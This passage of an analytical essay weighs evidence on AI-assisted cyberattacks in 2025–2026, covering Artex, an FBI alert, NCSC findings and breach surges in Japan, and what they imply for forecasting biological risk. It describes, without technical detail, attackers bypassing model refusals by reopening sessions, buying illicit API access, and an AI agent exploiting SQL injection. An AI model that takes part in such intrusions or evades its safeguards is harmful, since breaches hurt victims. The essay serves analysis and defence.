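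Beaumont, who tracks many ransomware groups, pointed out that the paper described nearly all the major ones as AI users without giving evidence. The paper included Emotet, malicious software that appeared long before criminals had today's language models. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in the autumn of 2025 and said it was being revised.

Even with better evidence about the groups, the figure would not have shown how many attacks involved AI. If a group carried out 100 attacks and used a chatbot to correct the spelling in one ransom note, all 100 would count as attacks by people who use AI. The incidents were real, but the paper didn't establish what AI had contributed to them. Anyone can check a PoC by rerunning it, but checking this figure would require the researchers' reasons for classifying each group.

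### A zero-day made with AI

In May 2026 Google reported that it had found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that the group had probably developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google thought it might have stopped them by discovering the exploit first and helping to get the flaw fixed.

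Google based its conclusion on the exploit's code, which had an invented CVSS score and the tidy style and long explanations typical of a language model. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, but few organizations had access to it, so the criminals had probably used another model.

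### The autumn of 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. The warning seemed premature for a while. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 22, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that attacks did not rise comparably.

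Reports of data breaches in Japan rose abruptly in October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April through June, and an average of about seven a day from April through September. In the first 16 days of October it received 830, or about 52 a day.

The number of attacks may have risen less than that. Each company has to report its own breach, so one attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers. The figures are also preliminary, and the article says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers another explanation, that AI helped foreign hackers overcome the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies. If so, AI contributed to the rise partly through its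 skill at Japanese, which hacking tests don't measure.

Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed about October reported large increases in breaches, many between 30 and 100 percent. The Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7's count rose by 41 percent, though its number of severe incidents stayed level.

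Some of the firms counted requests for help. These counts can exaggerate a rise when firms are too busy to take every case, because a victim turned away by one firm will call another and be counted again. Counts of the incidents that firms worked on are less affected, and several of them rose by more than half.

British officials were slower to see a rise. On November 3 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. So attacks had probably already been increasing for weeks when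 the head of the NCSC predicted a rise.

### How investigators recognize AI

Much of the official evidence concerns Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it run an attack. A Chinese security engineer released it in August 2026. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert that the FBI issued about it on November 13. Attackers had used Artex to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers broke into a backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers.

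On December 5 the FBI issued a broader warning about attacks on governments and companies since at least October. An executive order requires the agency to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so the term's use in the warning's title doesn't mean that the attackers had an extraordinary new model.

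The FBI's warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes how to recognize AI in an attack. An AI agent makes decisions quickly, rewrites a failed request within moments and immediately tries any password it finds. Artex also leaves more specific traces, such as the word "artex" in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website.

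The label is good evidence when present, though an attacker can change it. Speed is more ambiguous, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Quickly adapting to an unexpected error is better evidence, since a simple script would usually repeat the same request or stop.

The FBI also published about 100 IP addresses, the kind of indicator missing from Anthropic's 2025 report. It advised organizations to check the addresses against other evidence before blocking them, because an address that an attacker used one week may belong to an innocent customer the next. But the warning doesn't identify the models behind the attacks. Artex works with any language model, according to Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. If an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no company has a record of the conversation unless somebody seizes or finds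 the machine.

With so little direct evidence, people can easily blame AI for too much. In November, outages hit Microsoft's services, American banks and air traffic just as the FBI published its alert about Artex. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not connected any of the outages to Artex. Organizations hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found may even have caused some of them.

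The Reuters story in Claims Journal mentions the theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance alongside breaches attributed to AI, but doesn't explain what part, if any, AI played in the theft.

### Old flaws

The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It also said that the AI tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but that they still provided "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

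Both statements can be true. Suppose a criminal attacks two companies a week and breaks into 10 percent of them, which is one company every five weeks. An AI agent that attacks 100 companies a week and breaks into only 2 percent of them would break into two a week, ten times as many. The agent is worse at hacking than the criminal and uses no new techniques, but it does much more damage.

In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a place where the website passed a visitor's text to its database as a command. Programmers have known about this mistake, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described the case at a conference (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

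The Argentine attack was closer to research from 2024, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited known flaws. It didn't need anything like Mythos Preview's exploits for Firefox. The FBI described attackers who combined several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a network, which resembles the AI Security Institute's test on a simulated company network.

The NCSC's finding may partly reflect which attacks are easiest to notice. AI agents currently generate a lot of detectable activity as they try one weakness after another, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

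Newly discovered flaws also caused at least one alarm in October, when several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old, unnoticed vulnerabilities in PHP. That month, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with PHP flaws that attackers had exploited. If these were the same flaws, AI's ability to find vulnerabilities contributed to real attacks, although the researchers, not the attackers, had used the AI.

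### Cheap models and resold access

Attackers may not have needed the best models if the attacks needed no new abilities. The NCSC attributes the rise to free attack programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to models that companies run on their own servers. Loui said that many attackers use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, they start a new session and ask again.

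The timing fits this explanation fairly well. The FBI dates the first Artex attacks to August, the month the program came out and four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot didn't publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 4, so that model's release can't explain what happened in October.

On this reading, restricting the most capable models could have prevented few of the autumn's attacks. That is probably true of the attacks investigators have described, but less certain for the overall rise in attacks, because resellers can offer access to a leading company's model as easily as to a cheap one, and neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published a breakdown of attacks by model.

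It also doesn't follow that leading models are harmless. Companies had restricted outside access to the most capable ones or put classifiers around them. The lack of attacks using these models' abilities could mean that those precautions worked or that attackers didn't need such models. The autumn data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Was the forecast right?

The main events happened in this order:

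| Date | Demonstration | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A GPT-4 agent exploits known flaws | |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws and writes exploits | |
| May 2026 | | Google reports a zero-day exploit probably made with AI |
| August 2026 | | Attackers begin using Artex |
| October 2026 | | Breach reports surge in Japan, and most surveyed firms see increases |
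| December 2026 | Two models pass the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test | |

People who treated the demonstrations as a warning that AI would lead to more attacks were right. Those who wanted to wait for attacks first would have lost at least several months of preparation. But this is one case, and attacks sometimes rise for other reasons. Suppose that attacks surge within a year of 75 percent of alarming demonstrations if demonstrations are a good guide, and 25 percent if they aren't. Someone who began undecided should now be 75 percent confident that they are a good guide:

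(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

A forecast of particular kinds of attack is a harder test. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest patches. This described later events well. The agency also thought the most significant development would probably be AI's help in finding flaws and writing exploits. Google's case supports this, but the autumn attacks mostly don't.

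The demonstrations were therefore a better guide to what AI could do than to what attackers would choose. Researchers test the hardest tasks a new model can do, while criminals use the cheapest method that works. A test of how many ordinary companies an old, free model could break into for $1,000 might have predicted the autumn's attacks better than a test of the newest model on Firefox.

In the AI Security Institute's latest result, two models solved its hardest simulated network, in which the testers had not planted a flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If such tests predict what attackers will do, investigators should start to find more attacks in which AI discovered a previously unknown way in. The tests will look like a poor guide to attackers' behavior if attackers are still using old flaws a year or two after similar models become widely available.

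### Waiting for an incident in biology

The rise in hacking doesn't imply that biological attacks will follow demonstrations in biology. Thousands of criminals were already breaking into computers for money, and AI let them do it faster. Very few people try to make biological weapons, and they still have to do the laboratory work. A tool that multiplies attacks by ten matters a lot when there are thousands a year, but much less when there is one every few decades, unless it also persuades or enables new people to try.

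The Artex case is more relevant to biology. Its developer deleted the original after people had misused it, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition already existed. The FBI said in November that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet. Because the withdrawal came only after an incident, it was too late to do much good. The same would be true of a biological AI model whose weights anyone could download.

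Waiting is also more dangerous in biology. The autumn's attacks harmed many people, but most victims could change passwords, restore files and install patches, and officials could learn from one attack before the next. Britain's cybersecurity agency did not report a marked rise in attacks until about two months after it began. If a contagious virus spread unnoticed for that long, the first incident could be catastrophic.

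Even an incident might not settle the argument about AI's role. Investigators of hacking have thousands of cases and detailed logs, but they still can't say which models mattered most or how many attacks would have happened without AI. After a biological attack, investigators might find a chatbot conversation on the attacker's computer, and a skeptic could reasonably ask whether a textbook would have been enough.
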